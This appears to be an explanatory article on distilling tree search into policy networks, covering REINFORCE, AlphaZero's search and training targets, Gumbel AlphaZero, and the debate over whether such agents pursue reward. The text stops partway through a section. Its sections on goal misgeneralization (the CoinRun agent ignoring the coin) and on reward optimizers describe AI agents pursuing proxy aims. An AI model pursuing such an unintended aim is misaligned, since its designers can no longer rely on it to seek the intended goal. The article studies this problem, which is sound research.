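# Distilling tree search into policy networks, and what the distilled policy comes to value

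## Learning from reward, learning from search, and what it means for a policy to value something

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make better choices using a reward, a number that the training process assigns to what happens. In a board game, the reward is usually 1 for a win and -1 for a loss. Some of the strongest such programs, including DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, learn from tree search as well as from the final result. Before each move, they run a search that simulates many continuations and compares where they lead. The training process then adjusts a neural network to reproduce the search's choices. Training a fast network on the output of a slower process is called distillation.

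After training, the network can pick moves without search, but it is not obvious what it then steers towards. The planner it learned from pursues an outcome in a fairly literal sense, but the network was trained only on the results of the planner's search. This matters to AI safety researchers because people use trained networks in situations that training never covered, where a network's behaviour depends on what it learned.

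### States, policies and two kinds of value

A state is the situation a program faces, such as a position on a board, and an action is one of the things it can do there. A policy gives a probability, written π(a|s), for each possible action a in each state s. A policy network is a neural network that computes these probabilities. An episode is one complete run, such as a game, and the return is the total reward from some point to the end of the episode.

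The word "value" has two meanings here. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the return a program is predicted to get from that state if it keeps following its policy. Many systems train a network to output this number, called the value estimate. In ordinary speech, what people value is what they care about. Predicting something doesn't require caring about it, just as a forecaster can predict rain without wanting it. "Aim" is a better word for the second meaning, and we can see an aim in the outcomes that behaviour moves toward, regardless of the value estimate.

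### Two ways to change a policy

The simplest training is trial and error. The program plays an episode, and the actions it took become more likely or less likely according to the return that followed. In REINFORCE, the classic rule of this type, each action *a* taken in a state *s* changes the network's weights θ as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

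Here G is the return and α is a small step size. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. A high return produces a long step in that direction, a negative return produces a step in the opposite direction, and a return of zero produces no step. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient of the probability by the action's current probability, so that common actions don't gain an advantage merely by being sampled more often.

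The rule credits every move in a won game with the same positive G, even blunders, so only averaging over a great many games separates the moves that helped from those that didn't. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline from G, often the value estimate of the state, which reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction.

REINFORCE is model-free, meaning the program never predicts what an action would lead to. A model-based method uses a model of the environment, either the rules themselves or a learned predictor of next states and rewards, to compare actions before taking one. Tree search is model-based. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the kind relevant here, simulates sequences of actions from the current state, runs more simulations of the sequences that have turned out well so far, and then takes the action it simulated most often.

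Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) combined the two in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, using a procedure they called expert iteration. The current network plays games against itself, and a search finds better moves than the network's own in positions from those games. The network trains to match these moves, then guides the next round of searches. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes this as a version of approximate policy iteration, an older scheme that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Expert iteration differs in that its search improves the policy by looking several moves ahead at a time instead of one.

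Training then minimizes the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities and the search's visit counts:

$$L = -\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here n(s,a) is the number of simulations that went through action *a*, and n(s) is the total. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares, which are the search target. (AlphaZero uses the same idea with some additions.) The reward is used earlier, in the search, and affects the policy network only through the visit shares. The loss itself does not contain G.

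Those proportions carry more information than the best move alone. Anthony and colleagues trained two networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. One learned from the single move the search chose, the other from the visit counts. After 100,000 examples, they mispredicted the search's move about equally often (47.0% and 47.7% of the time), yet the visit-count network was stronger by about 50 Elo points, a rating gap that corresponds to an expected score of roughly 57%. Training on visit counts penalizes a network lightly for confusing two nearly equal moves and heavily for confusing a good move with a bad one. After training on three more batches of data, the visit-count network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned from.

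They also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, using the same architecture and starting network. Expert iteration reached stronger play with fewer network evaluations, and its results varied little from run to run. This is good evidence about playing strength, but it doesn't show what either network was steering towards.

### One state, two actions

A toy case with one state and two actions, A and B, shows the difference exactly. A earns a reward of 0, B earns 1, and the policy initially chooses B with probability 0.1.

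Under plain REINFORCE, an episode in which the program picks A changes nothing, because G is zero. The first B comes after 10 episodes on average (1/0.1), and the chance of seeing no B in ten episodes is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Suppose the network holds one score per action and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax. When the program picks B, the gradient raises B's score by 0.9 and lowers A's by 0.9 per unit of step size, so a step size of 0.5 takes B's probability from 0.10 to about 0.21. Averaged over all episodes, including those where the program picks A, the change in B's score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With a baseline, an unrewarded A counts as slightly worse than expected, so the update raises B's score a little and lowers A's. The average stays at 0.09, and the program still has no evidence that B is rewarded until it tries B.

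If the program instead has a search with access to the rules, it might run 100 simulations, try both actions, find that B leads to 1 and A to 0, and end with 95 visits to B. The search target is then 0.95 for B and 0.05 for A. The cross-entropy gradient on B's score is the target minus the current probability, 0.95 - 0.10 = 0.85, and it applies in the first episode even if the program plays A. The same step size again raises B's probability to about 0.21, but without the ten-episode wait. The average push per episode is more than nine times as large.

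The advantage grows as rewards get harder to stumble on. If the reward lay behind five choices in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, trial and error would need 100,000 episodes on average to hit it once. (A search would have to find the line as well, of course, and it pays for its labels in simulations.)

For the question of aims, the final policy matters more than how quickly training reaches it. If we stop REINFORCE when the probability of B reaches 0.95 and run distillation until it matches its target, the two policies are the same, and nobody could tell from their probabilities which procedure produced them. If learning from search produces a different kind of policy, the difference has to appear in larger networks, in how they compute their choices and in what they do in states that training did not include.

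### Swapping the rewards

Suppose the rewards are swapped after training, so that A earns 1 and B earns 0. The distilled network alone still chooses B 95% of the time and averages 0.05 reward per episode, because neither its weights nor its input, the state, has changed. If plain REINFORCE training resumed, it would take 20 episodes on average to choose A and receive the first reward. A search using the new rules tries A, finds the reward of 1, and switches to A on the next move, without retraining.

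That holds only if the search reaches the new reward. When the network's probabilities guide the search, it starts out heavily weighted towards B and needs some exploration to counter this. Anthony and colleagues' formula guarantees that every available move is simulated at least once. In a longer game, the search often stops before the end and uses an estimate of the value at that point, called the leaf evaluation. If the network learned that estimate under the old rewards, the search can still return the old answer.

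The reward-change test changes which outcomes earn reward and checks whether behaviour changes before any retraining. Psychologists used it first and called it outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson reported the effect in 1981, according to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then paired eating the pellets with illness by injecting lithium chloride. Back at the lever, these rats pressed less than rats that had experienced the pellets and the illness separately. The lever delivered nothing during this final test, so the rats could not have learned from new experience that pressing now led to something unpleasant.

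Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it drops in this test and habitual if it persists. A habitual rat keeps pressing the lever for a pellet it would refuse to eat. The distinction parallels the one between model-based and model-free learning. On the standard reading, a goal-directed rat combines what it knows about the lever with what it now knows about the pellet, while a habitual rat responds to the situation in the way past reinforcement trained it to.

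Animals can switch between goal-directed and habitual control. Bouton's (2021) review of work from his own laboratory, *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that free lever-pressing can become a habit after about 360 rewarded presses, whereas rats that earned pellets only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after about 1,054. Predictable reward seems to promote habit, since a habit formed when every tone brought a pellet but not when a random half of the tones did. Bouton also argues that habit learning suppresses goal-directed control without erasing it, because a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can bring it back. A failed test therefore identifies what controls the behaviour at that moment, but is weaker evidence that the animal has no knowledge of the outcome.

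If the devaluation procedure fails to reduce the outcome's value to the subject, a goal-directed action will look like a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns about this error. Devaluation may also change only part of the behaviour. Balleine and colleagues trained rats to make two responses in sequence for sucrose. After a single pairing of sucrose with illness, the rats made the second response less often, but not the first. The first response fell only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again before the test.

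Learning algorithms show something similar. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) models a test of machines on the animal experiments. A program trains in a world with exits at opposite sides, one giving a reward of 4 and the other 2, until it settles on the better one. The experimenters then cut the 4 to 1 and retrain the program only from starting points right beside that exit. A one-way passage stops it from going back, so it sees nothing of the rest of the world under the new rewards. When the experimenters then return it to the middle, a good planner should go straight to the other exit.

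On a small grid, a planner that recomputed its value estimates throughout the world did this and scored a regret of zero. Regret here is the total number of training steps, weighted by the share of test runs that failed. Two standard model-free methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, scored about 14,900 and 39,500. On a harder task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, DeepMind's MuZero, which plans in a model it has learned, scored 2,240 at best, against 7,300 for Sarsa, so it behaved like neither a model-free learner nor an ideal planner.

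Planning does not by itself make behaviour sensitive to a change in reward. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) built three small planners that learned the original task about equally fast. Only one adapted, and it kept updating its value estimates for states picked at random from the whole environment. Another updated only the state it was currently in. During the second phase it never left the area around the devalued exit, so its estimates everywhere else became outdated. The planners that failed earned less than Sarsa, which kept going to the old exit and collecting its reward of 1, while they mostly wandered back and forth without earning anything.

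### Aims, proxies and goal misgeneralization

A policy that fails the reward-change test might be a set of reflexes, or it might be competently pursuing something other than what now earns reward. The test does not distinguish these cases, so "aim" needs a separate definition. A policy's aim is what its behaviour steers towards, as shown when things that occurred together in training no longer do. A proxy is something that accompanied reward in training but did not earn it. Neither definition requires the policy to have feelings or wishes.

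*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard demonstration, using a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth a reward of 10. It learned by trial and error on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right end, generally ignoring the coin. It was still skilled in the new setting, but the aim it had learned turned out to be a proxy for the intended one. Goal misgeneralization means competently pursuing, in a new situation, an aim other than the one training was meant to instil.

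Langosco and colleagues also give a more formal version. They compare how probable the observed behaviour is if it comes from an agent optimizing some reward function with how probable it is if it comes from a fixed device that has no goal. A policy misgeneralizes when the agent explanation is more probable on average and the policy earns low reward in the new environment. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define how low the reward must be. Several aims may also fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent could have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and it took extra experiments to favour "move right" over "move to the wall".

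Policies learn proxies partly because they are easier. Moving right requires less of a network than finding a coin. A policy that pursues a proxy also loses little reward as long as training seldom separates the proxy from the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that when such separating situations are rare enough, a policy with the wrong aim can be approximately optimal by the usual standard, average return. If one level in a thousand separates coin from wall, and the wall-seeker earns nothing there, it loses a tenth of a percent of its reward. In practice, though, a small share of separating levels can help considerably. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

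In the same experiments, the two senses of "value" differed within one agent. The CoinRun policy had learned to move in a particular direction, while the value estimate trained alongside it assigned high value to a particular location, so inferring the agent's aim from its value estimate would have given the wrong answer.

### Two hypotheses about the distilled network

CoinRun's agent learned from reward. Would a network that learned from a search have gone for the coin?

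According to the carry-over hypothesis, a network trained on search targets learns to pursue the outcome as well as to copy the moves. Each target comes from comparing outcomes, and training covers a huge variety of states, including many where following a rule of thumb would lead to a different action than comparing outcomes would. If a chess search finds a forced mate that requires giving up the queen, for example, the network has to match that move too. With enough such cases, the simplest way to fit them all may be to compute something like the comparison itself. The Hex result makes this somewhat plausible, since a network without any search played competitively against the search it had copied.

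The better-labels hypothesis is more deflationary. The loss depends only on how closely the policy matches the search's proportions, so all policies that match them in the training states do equally well. If a perfect search for the coin is run in CoinRun with the coin always at the right end, its target on every level is the route to the right end. A search for the wall would produce the same targets. Distillation cannot remove an ambiguity that is present in every training state. Removing it requires different states, which would also have helped the trial-and-error agent.

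That argument looks decisive for CoinRun but much less so for chess, where winning and gaining material often require different moves. The two hypotheses are also harder to distinguish in chess, because both predict strong moves in familiar positions and differ on unfamiliar ones. If the network learns to pursue the outcome as the search does, then even without search it should choose the winning action where the usual proxies mislead, and do so more often than a trial-and-error network that did equally well in training. Its internal computations should also contain some form of look-ahead. If the search targets are only better labels, the network should rely on whatever proxies its training states did not rule out. Neither hypothesis predicts that a frozen network would pass the reward-change test in the two-action case, because its input there contains no information about the change.

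## AlphaZero: how the search trains the network

What a network can learn about outcomes from a search depends on which of the search's results it is trained on. Expert iteration, the procedure behind the Hex results, is the simplest case. Anthony and colleagues call the tree search the expert and the policy network the apprentice. The expert explores one position at a time in depth, and the apprentice has to generalize from those positions to all others, producing its move probabilities in a single quick pass.

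The apprentice also improves the expert. On a 9×9 Hex board, the plain search ran 10,000 simulations per move and evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. When Anthony and colleagues gave extra weight to moves to which the apprentice gave high probability, the search won 97% of its games against the plain version. Running the network halved the search's speed, but the gain outweighed the slowdown, since a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. Later apprentices learned from stronger searches and comfortably outperformed earlier experts, even though the apprentices played without search. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both ran 10,000 simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000.

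In policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE, one network must both discover good plans and generalize them. In expert iteration, the search discovers the plans and the network only has to generalize them. Anthony and colleagues attribute their stable training to this split. They argue that the search's plans don't overfit to the current opponent because it considers several replies to each move it recommends, while a policy-gradient network learns only from the replies its opponent plays.

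### One game of self-play, step by step

DeepMind independently developed the same idea for Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the result, AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduces AlphaZero, a more general version.

AlphaZero has a single network that takes a position *s* and outputs a probability p(a) for each move *a* and a value estimate *v* between -1 and 1. The weights start out random, and the program contains no information about the game except its rules. It plays both sides of every training game and runs a search of 800 simulations before each move.

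A simulation starts at the current position and works down a tree of possible continuations. For each move, the tree stores the prior P(s,a), which is the network's probability for the move, the visit count N(s,a), and the average result so far, Q(s,a). At each position the simulation takes the move with the highest score under a formula known as PUCT:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(s,a) + \frac{c\,\sqrt{T}}{N(s,a) + 1}\; P(s,a)$$

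Here *T* is the number of visits so far to all the moves from that position, added together. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves to which the network assigns a high probability and which the search has seldom tried. This bonus shrinks each time the search visits the move and grows slowly as it visits other moves. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. On the opponent's turns, the formula uses values from the opponent's side, so the search favours moves that are good for the opponent.

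Eventually the simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The search adds the position and runs the network on it once to get priors for the available moves and a value estimate, which serves as the leaf evaluation. If the game has ended, the search uses the actual result instead. Unlike the Hex program, AlphaZero plays no random games from the leaf.

The search then passes the evaluation back up the path. Each move on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the mean of all the evaluations below it. Traditional chess engines use minimax, which assigns a position the value of its best continuation. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network better, because the network's errors tend to cancel out across a large subtree, whereas minimax carries the biggest error up to the root. The drawback is that a single strong reply by the opponent lowers a move's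 Q only gradually, as more simulations go through that reply.

After the last simulation, the search converts its visit counts into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favor the most visited move. At τ = 1 they equal the visit shares, and as τ approaches zero the probability of the most visited move approaches 1. AlphaZero draws its moves in proportion to the visit counts during training and plays the most visited move in matches. In training it also mixes random noise into the priors at the root, so that the search sometimes explores moves to which the network gives low probability.

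When the game ends, the rules give a result *z*: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. The program stores each position together with its search probabilities π and the result as seen by the player whose turn it was. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce a combined loss:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 \; - \; \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a) \; + \; k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the result. The second is the cross-entropy from expert iteration, and the third, scaled by a small constant *k*, discourages large weights. In chess, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games, making 700,000 updates on 4,096 positions each.

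### A search by hand

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let *c* be 1, let untried moves have a Q of 0, and leave out the noise. Simulations through A return 0, an even position, and those through B return -0.4. The first simulation through C returns 0.4, and the second goes a move deeper and returns 0.8, which brings C's average to 0.6. Later simulations through C return 0.6, so the average stays there.

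| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (tie, highest prior) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | B | -0.4 |
| 3 | 0.35 | -0.19 | 0.28 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 0.29 | -0.14 | 0.35 | C | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.33 | -0.10 | 0.60 | C | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.37 | -0.06 | 0.75 | C | 0.6 |

By the fourth simulation, for example, the search has made three visits in total, two of them to A. A's score is 0 + 0.5 × √3 / 3 = 0.29. C has no visits, so its score is 0.2 × √3 / 1 = 0.35, and the search tries it for the first time. C then stays ahead through the tenth simulation, when it leads A by 0.69 to 0.50.

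The final visit counts are 2, 1 and 7, so the search target is 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.7 for C. Starting from the priors, a gradient step on the cross-entropy loss raises C's score by 0.5 per unit of step size and lowers A's by 0.3 and B's by 0.2.

Suppose the program plays C and loses. REINFORCE without a baseline would make C less likely, because the return is -1. In AlphaZero, the policy target for C is still 0.7, and losing the game changes only the value target, which is -1 for this position. The defeat affects the policy later, by changing the value estimates that future searches use at their leaves.

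### What the value estimate predicts

In the example, the search's value for the position is the average over all ten simulations, (2 × 0 - 0.4 + 7 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.38. AlphaZero trains its value estimate to predict *z* rather than this average, where *z* is the final result of a game in which both sides searched before every move.

Anthony and colleagues instead trained the Hex program's value estimate on games between apprentices playing without search, because playing enough games with full searches was far beyond their computing budget. The two networks therefore predict different things, though both outputs are called "value". A position that is winning only for a player who calculates accurately should get a high value from AlphaZero and a lower one from the Hex network. If AlphaZero's policy network plays on its own, the value estimate still describes how a stronger player with search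 would do.

Developers have tried training on the search's value, *q*, instead. Cyanogenoid, who develops the open-source AlphaZero-style program Leela Chess Zero, discusses the idea in *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation*. A single game result, *z*, is a noisy label, since one late blunder changes it for every earlier position. The search's value averages many evaluations, so training on it amounts to distilling a stronger version of the network into itself. But *q* comes largely from the network's own estimates, so errors can reinforce themselves in a feedback loop. A search of limited depth also misses whatever lies beyond that depth. Cyanogenoid therefore favours averaging *q* and *z*, which gives (0.38 - 1) / 2 = -0.31 in the example.

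That article's experiments support the idea only by analogy. They trained a small student network on a fixed dataset of chess games, with a large network as its teacher. The student's policy loss was 1.546, compared with 1.591 for the same small network without a teacher and 1.496 for the teacher, so distillation closed about half the gap. Both of the teacher's outputs came from a separate network that had finished training, which avoids the feedback loop that makes *q* risky in self-play.

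Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers compared several targets directly in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*. Their concern was exploration. AlphaZero makes some deliberately random choices in training, so *z* measures how well an exploring player does, while in a match the program plays its best move every time. The alternatives take their values from the search tree:

| Target | What the value estimate learns to predict |
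|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The final result of the self-play game |
| soft-Z | The search's average value for the current position (0.38 in the example) |
| A0C | The search's average value after the most visited move (0.6 in the example) |
| A0GB | The network's estimate at the end of the line of most visited moves |

The A0GB target removes the effect of exploratory moves from the value, but it is noisier because it depends on a single evaluation at the end of the line, where the search has made few visits.

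A small example shows how exploration can affect the original target. The player starts at the left end of a corridor and can move right, up or down. Stepping up ends the episode with a reward of 0, stepping down ends it with -1, and reaching the far right earns 0.1. The best policy is to go right every time. But a player who sometimes slips down on the way has to reach the end more than ten times for each slip to average more than 0. If exploration causes slips more often than that, going right is a worse choice for the exploring player than stepping up, and the value estimate correctly reflects this.

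Willemsen and colleagues trained a version of AlphaZero that used tables instead of a network, so limits on what a network can represent could not affect the results. After 40,000 episodes with 100 simulations per move, only the program trained with A0GB preferred going right in every state. The program visited a state near the end of the corridor 14 times with AlphaZero's target and 540 times with A0GB. AlphaZero's target had taught the program to avoid a route that was dangerous only because the program sometimes moved at random.

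In real games the difference was smaller. On Connect-Four and a 6×6 version of Breakthrough, programs trained with any of the three alternatives learned faster and ended up stronger than those trained with the original target, but they differed little from one another. These were small experiments, and AlphaZero's target evidently works well enough at a large scale. But the experiments show that the choice of value target can change which actions a program prefers, even when the rewards and the search stay the same.

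### Outcome and habit in the search target

The policy target has a similar complication. It would be natural to read the visit counts as a record of which moves lead to the best outcomes, but the priors also affect them. Grill and colleagues (2020) worked out how in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*. They showed that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the policy *y* that maximizes

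$$\sum_a Q(a)\, y(a) \; - \; \lambda_N \, \mathrm{KL}(P, y), \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

where N is the number of simulations and |A| the number of legal moves. The first part is the average outcome under *y*, according to the search. The second is a penalty for departing from the network's existing policy P. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical, and in this form it becomes infinite if *y* gives no probability at all to a move that P considers possible.

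The solution has a simple form:

$$\bar{\pi}(a) = \frac{\lambda_N \, P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

Here α is the number, larger than every Q, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A move gets more probability if its prior is high or its Q is close to the highest Q. In the example, λ is √10 / 13, or about 0.243, and α is about 0.665. The formula gives 0.18 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.75 for C, close to the actual visit shares of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.

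Grill and colleagues proved that each PUCT simulation takes the move whose extra visit would increase the objective fastest, so the visit shares keep moving towards the solution, even though no one designed PUCT to solve this problem. If the shares are computed with one extra visit added to each move, and the Q values settle, no share can be off by more than (|A| - 1) / (|A| + N). With |A| = 30 legal moves and N = 800 simulations, that is about 3.5 percentage points.

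The target therefore combines estimated outcomes with the network's existing policy, and the penalty for departing from that policy shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of simulations. With the same Q values, C's probability in the example rises from 0.75 after 10 simulations to 0.89 after 100 and 0.96 after 800. Repeated training also reduces the original policy's influence until the estimated outcomes dominate, because each round measures the penalty from the latest policy rather than the original one. If the network matched its target exactly every time, three rounds of ten simulations would take C from 0.20 to 0.75, then 0.93, then 0.98.

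This result shows that search training resembles trial-and-error learning. Model-free methods often maximize the same kind of objective, a value estimate minus a penalty for changing the policy too much. Grill and colleagues identify AlphaZero's update with one such method, MPO, except that the values come from a tree search. In the training objective, then, search contributes better estimates of where each move leads, which favours the better-labels hypothesis. But the carry-over hypothesis is about how the network computes its answers, which the objective doesn't determine.

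Training on visit counts also teaches the network to play inferior moves some of the time, because the search visits those moves partly to check them. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019) objected to this in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* because they wanted policies from which people could extract strategies. They trained their policies on the search's value for each move instead of its visit count. Across a range of board games, these policies spread their probability over fewer moves and were at least as strong as the ones trained on counts. So when an AlphaZero-style policy spreads its probability over several moves, some of that spread comes from the search procedure and isn't evidence of competing aims.

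### When the search is certain to help

Expert iteration depends on the search being better than the network it corrects. It usually is. AlphaGo Zero, for example, plays far better with search than without it. But AlphaZero's search isn't guaranteed to improve on the network, and *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example where it fails to.

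Three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing at random from these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries the two likeliest moves picks one of them and earns 0. The visit counts then give a training target of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so training pushes the probability of the best move toward 0.

More simulations usually fix this, but even a long search can miss a move with a very low prior. Suppose the favourite move has a steady Q of 0.1 and a winning move has a prior of 0.002. With *c* at 1, the winning move's score after 800 simulations is only 0.002 × √800 = 0.057. This is below 0.1, so the search never tries the move. AlphaZero's root noise makes such oversights less likely but doesn't rule them out.

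Danihelka and colleagues replaced the noise with a different kind of randomness. Their method, Gumbel AlphaZero, draws a random number g(a) for each move from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the move's logit, its raw score before softmax. The Gumbel distribution has a convenient property: picking the move with the highest total is the same as sampling a move from the network's policy. Taking the top few totals gives a sample of several different moves. The search evaluates those and then chooses the one with the highest

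$$g(a) + \mathrm{logit}(a) + \sigma(Q(a))$$

where σ is any function that increases with Q.

Without the last term, σ(Q), the choice would be an ordinary sample from the network's policy. Adding it can change the choice only to a move with a higher Q. The new choice is therefore at least as good as the old one for every draw of the random numbers, and so at least as good on average. In the three-move case, the two sampled moves include the good one about 49% of the time. If σ is steep enough for the search to choose the good move whenever it is sampled, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

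Gumbel AlphaZero also changes the training target. It gives each untried move the average value of the network's current policy, then computes the target from the completed set of values as softmax(logit + σ(Q)). If the search tries only the two worthless moves, the third gets a value of 0.2 and the target shifts towards it, whereas training on visit counts would have pushed the network away from it.

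Danihelka and colleagues matched the best earlier results on Go, chess and Atari games, and did much better when using few simulations. On 9×9 Go, they trained with as few as two simulations per move. They also say that ordinary AlphaZero works well with many simulations. A provable improvement is still unusual for this kind of search, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

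The guarantee holds only if the search evaluates its moves correctly. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which builds on the method, lists reliable value estimates and correct backups among the assumptions. Most leaf evaluations come from a network that is still learning. If it overrates a certain kind of position, the search will improve the policy according to the network's estimates but may make it win fewer games. Only the final game results, through the value term of the loss, can correct that error, and only in positions that self-play reaches.

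### The search's choice without its reasons

For each position, AlphaZero's training data contain the search probabilities and the game's result. They omit the tree itself, including the lines the program examined, the replies that refuted a tempting move, and the Q values that made one move look better than another. In the ten-simulation example, the policy output is trained to match only the probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, whether C's high value came from a forced win or from a mistaken leaf evaluation.

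The policy output also receives some information about outcomes indirectly, because it shares most of its layers with the value output, and the value term trains those layers to predict who will win. In AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues compared this shared network with separate policy and value networks. Sharing made move prediction slightly worse, but it improved the value estimates and added about 600 Elo to the full program's strength. They attribute the gain partly to faster computation and partly to the network having to learn a common representation for both tasks. The policy output can therefore use features that help predict wins, though the loss doesn't require it to choose moves by comparing the wins they lead to.

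## The dispute over whether AlphaZero pursues reward

Researchers disagree about whether a program like AlphaZero pursues reward. Much of the argument goes back to Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner thinks many people mistake a cause of an agent's behaviour for its aim when they assume that training it with reward makes it seek reward.

### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

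Turner's main example is an AI that learns to put trash in a can. Whenever it succeeds, a person presses a button that delivers reward, and the update strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the AI later works out what the button does, it still has no particular motive to press it, because training has only strengthened computations about trash.

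The essay defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. As in the CoinRun experiment, the test of an agent's aim is what it chooses when two things that usually occur together are separated.

One objection is that training selects policies for earning high reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for earning reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects.

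Another objection relies on convergence theorems, which state that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it, so a large reward eventually affects choices in every state from which it can be reached. Turner replies that real agents don't meet the conditions of these theorems, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

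A note added in September 2023 limits the essay's scope to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which excludes AlphaZero. Turner had also considered a few model-based designs. He thought the main lessons carried over, but expected an agent's design to substantially affect which values it develops. He also accepts that AIXI, an idealized planner with unlimited computing power, explicitly maximizes reward. AlphaZero plans as AIXI does, but it has limited computing power and relies on a trained network, so the essay leaves open whether it also pursues reward.

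### The argument from search

Critics in the online discussions of the essay treat AlphaZero as a counterexample. They note that as the number of simulations grows, PUCT's bonus for an untried move keeps rising until the search tries that move. The winning move with a prior of 0.002, which the search missed with 800 simulations, gets its first visit after about 3,400 if the favourite move has the rest of the prior. With unlimited simulations, the search would cover the complete game tree, every line would end in an actual result, and errors in the leaf evaluations would no longer matter. On this view, the network is a cache that saves time by storing the results of earlier searches, and adding it doesn't change what the search computes.

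The critics also point out that these programs give up points or pieces when the search finds that doing so makes a win more likely, which a program that pursued points or pieces would not do.

The essay's defenders answer that AlphaZero searches only part of the tree and then relies on a learned evaluator. That evaluator learned from wins and losses, but the resulting system may pursue something that correlated with reward in past games, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. The defenders would call AlphaZero reward-driven only if most of its optimization came from searching over actual rewards. They doubt that it does, because the network is very strong without search.

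Part of this dispute is about wording. The defenders list winning as something that merely correlates with reward, while the critics treat winning as the reward. During a game of Go, the program can't get one without the other, because the rules determine the reward from the final board and the program can only make moves. The essay's test for a reward optimizer doesn't apply, since the program never gets to choose between winning and reward.

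The remaining question is whether AlphaZero pursues winning or a simpler proxy for it, such as capturing pieces. The argument about red objects helps the defenders less here than it might seem to, because reaching the red object coincided exactly with reward, whereas capturing pieces is neither necessary nor sufficient for winning. Whenever the search finds that a capture loses the game, training on the search target makes the network less likely to play it.

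### How far 1,600 simulations reach

The critics' argument is sound for unlimited search, so it matters how close the real search comes to that. In AlphaGo Zero's self-play, Silver and colleagues used 1,600 simulations per move, each of which added one position to the tree. A Go board has 361 points, so Black's first move and White's reply can be combined in 361 × 360 = 129,960 ways, about 80 times the number of simulations.

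The search concentrates on a few promising moves, which lets it look deeper. If it followed two moves from every position, 1,600 positions would make a tree about ten moves deep. If it followed only 1.1 on average, the tree would be about 50 moves deep. Professional games often last more than 200 moves. Real search trees are uneven, and a forced sequence can run much further than the average line, but for most of the game nearly all simulations stop well short of the end.

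We can write down how much of a move's score comes directly from reward. Let *f* be the share of simulations through the move that reach a finished game, *Z* the average result of those games, and *V* the average leaf evaluation of the other simulations. Then

$$Q = fZ + (1-f)V$$

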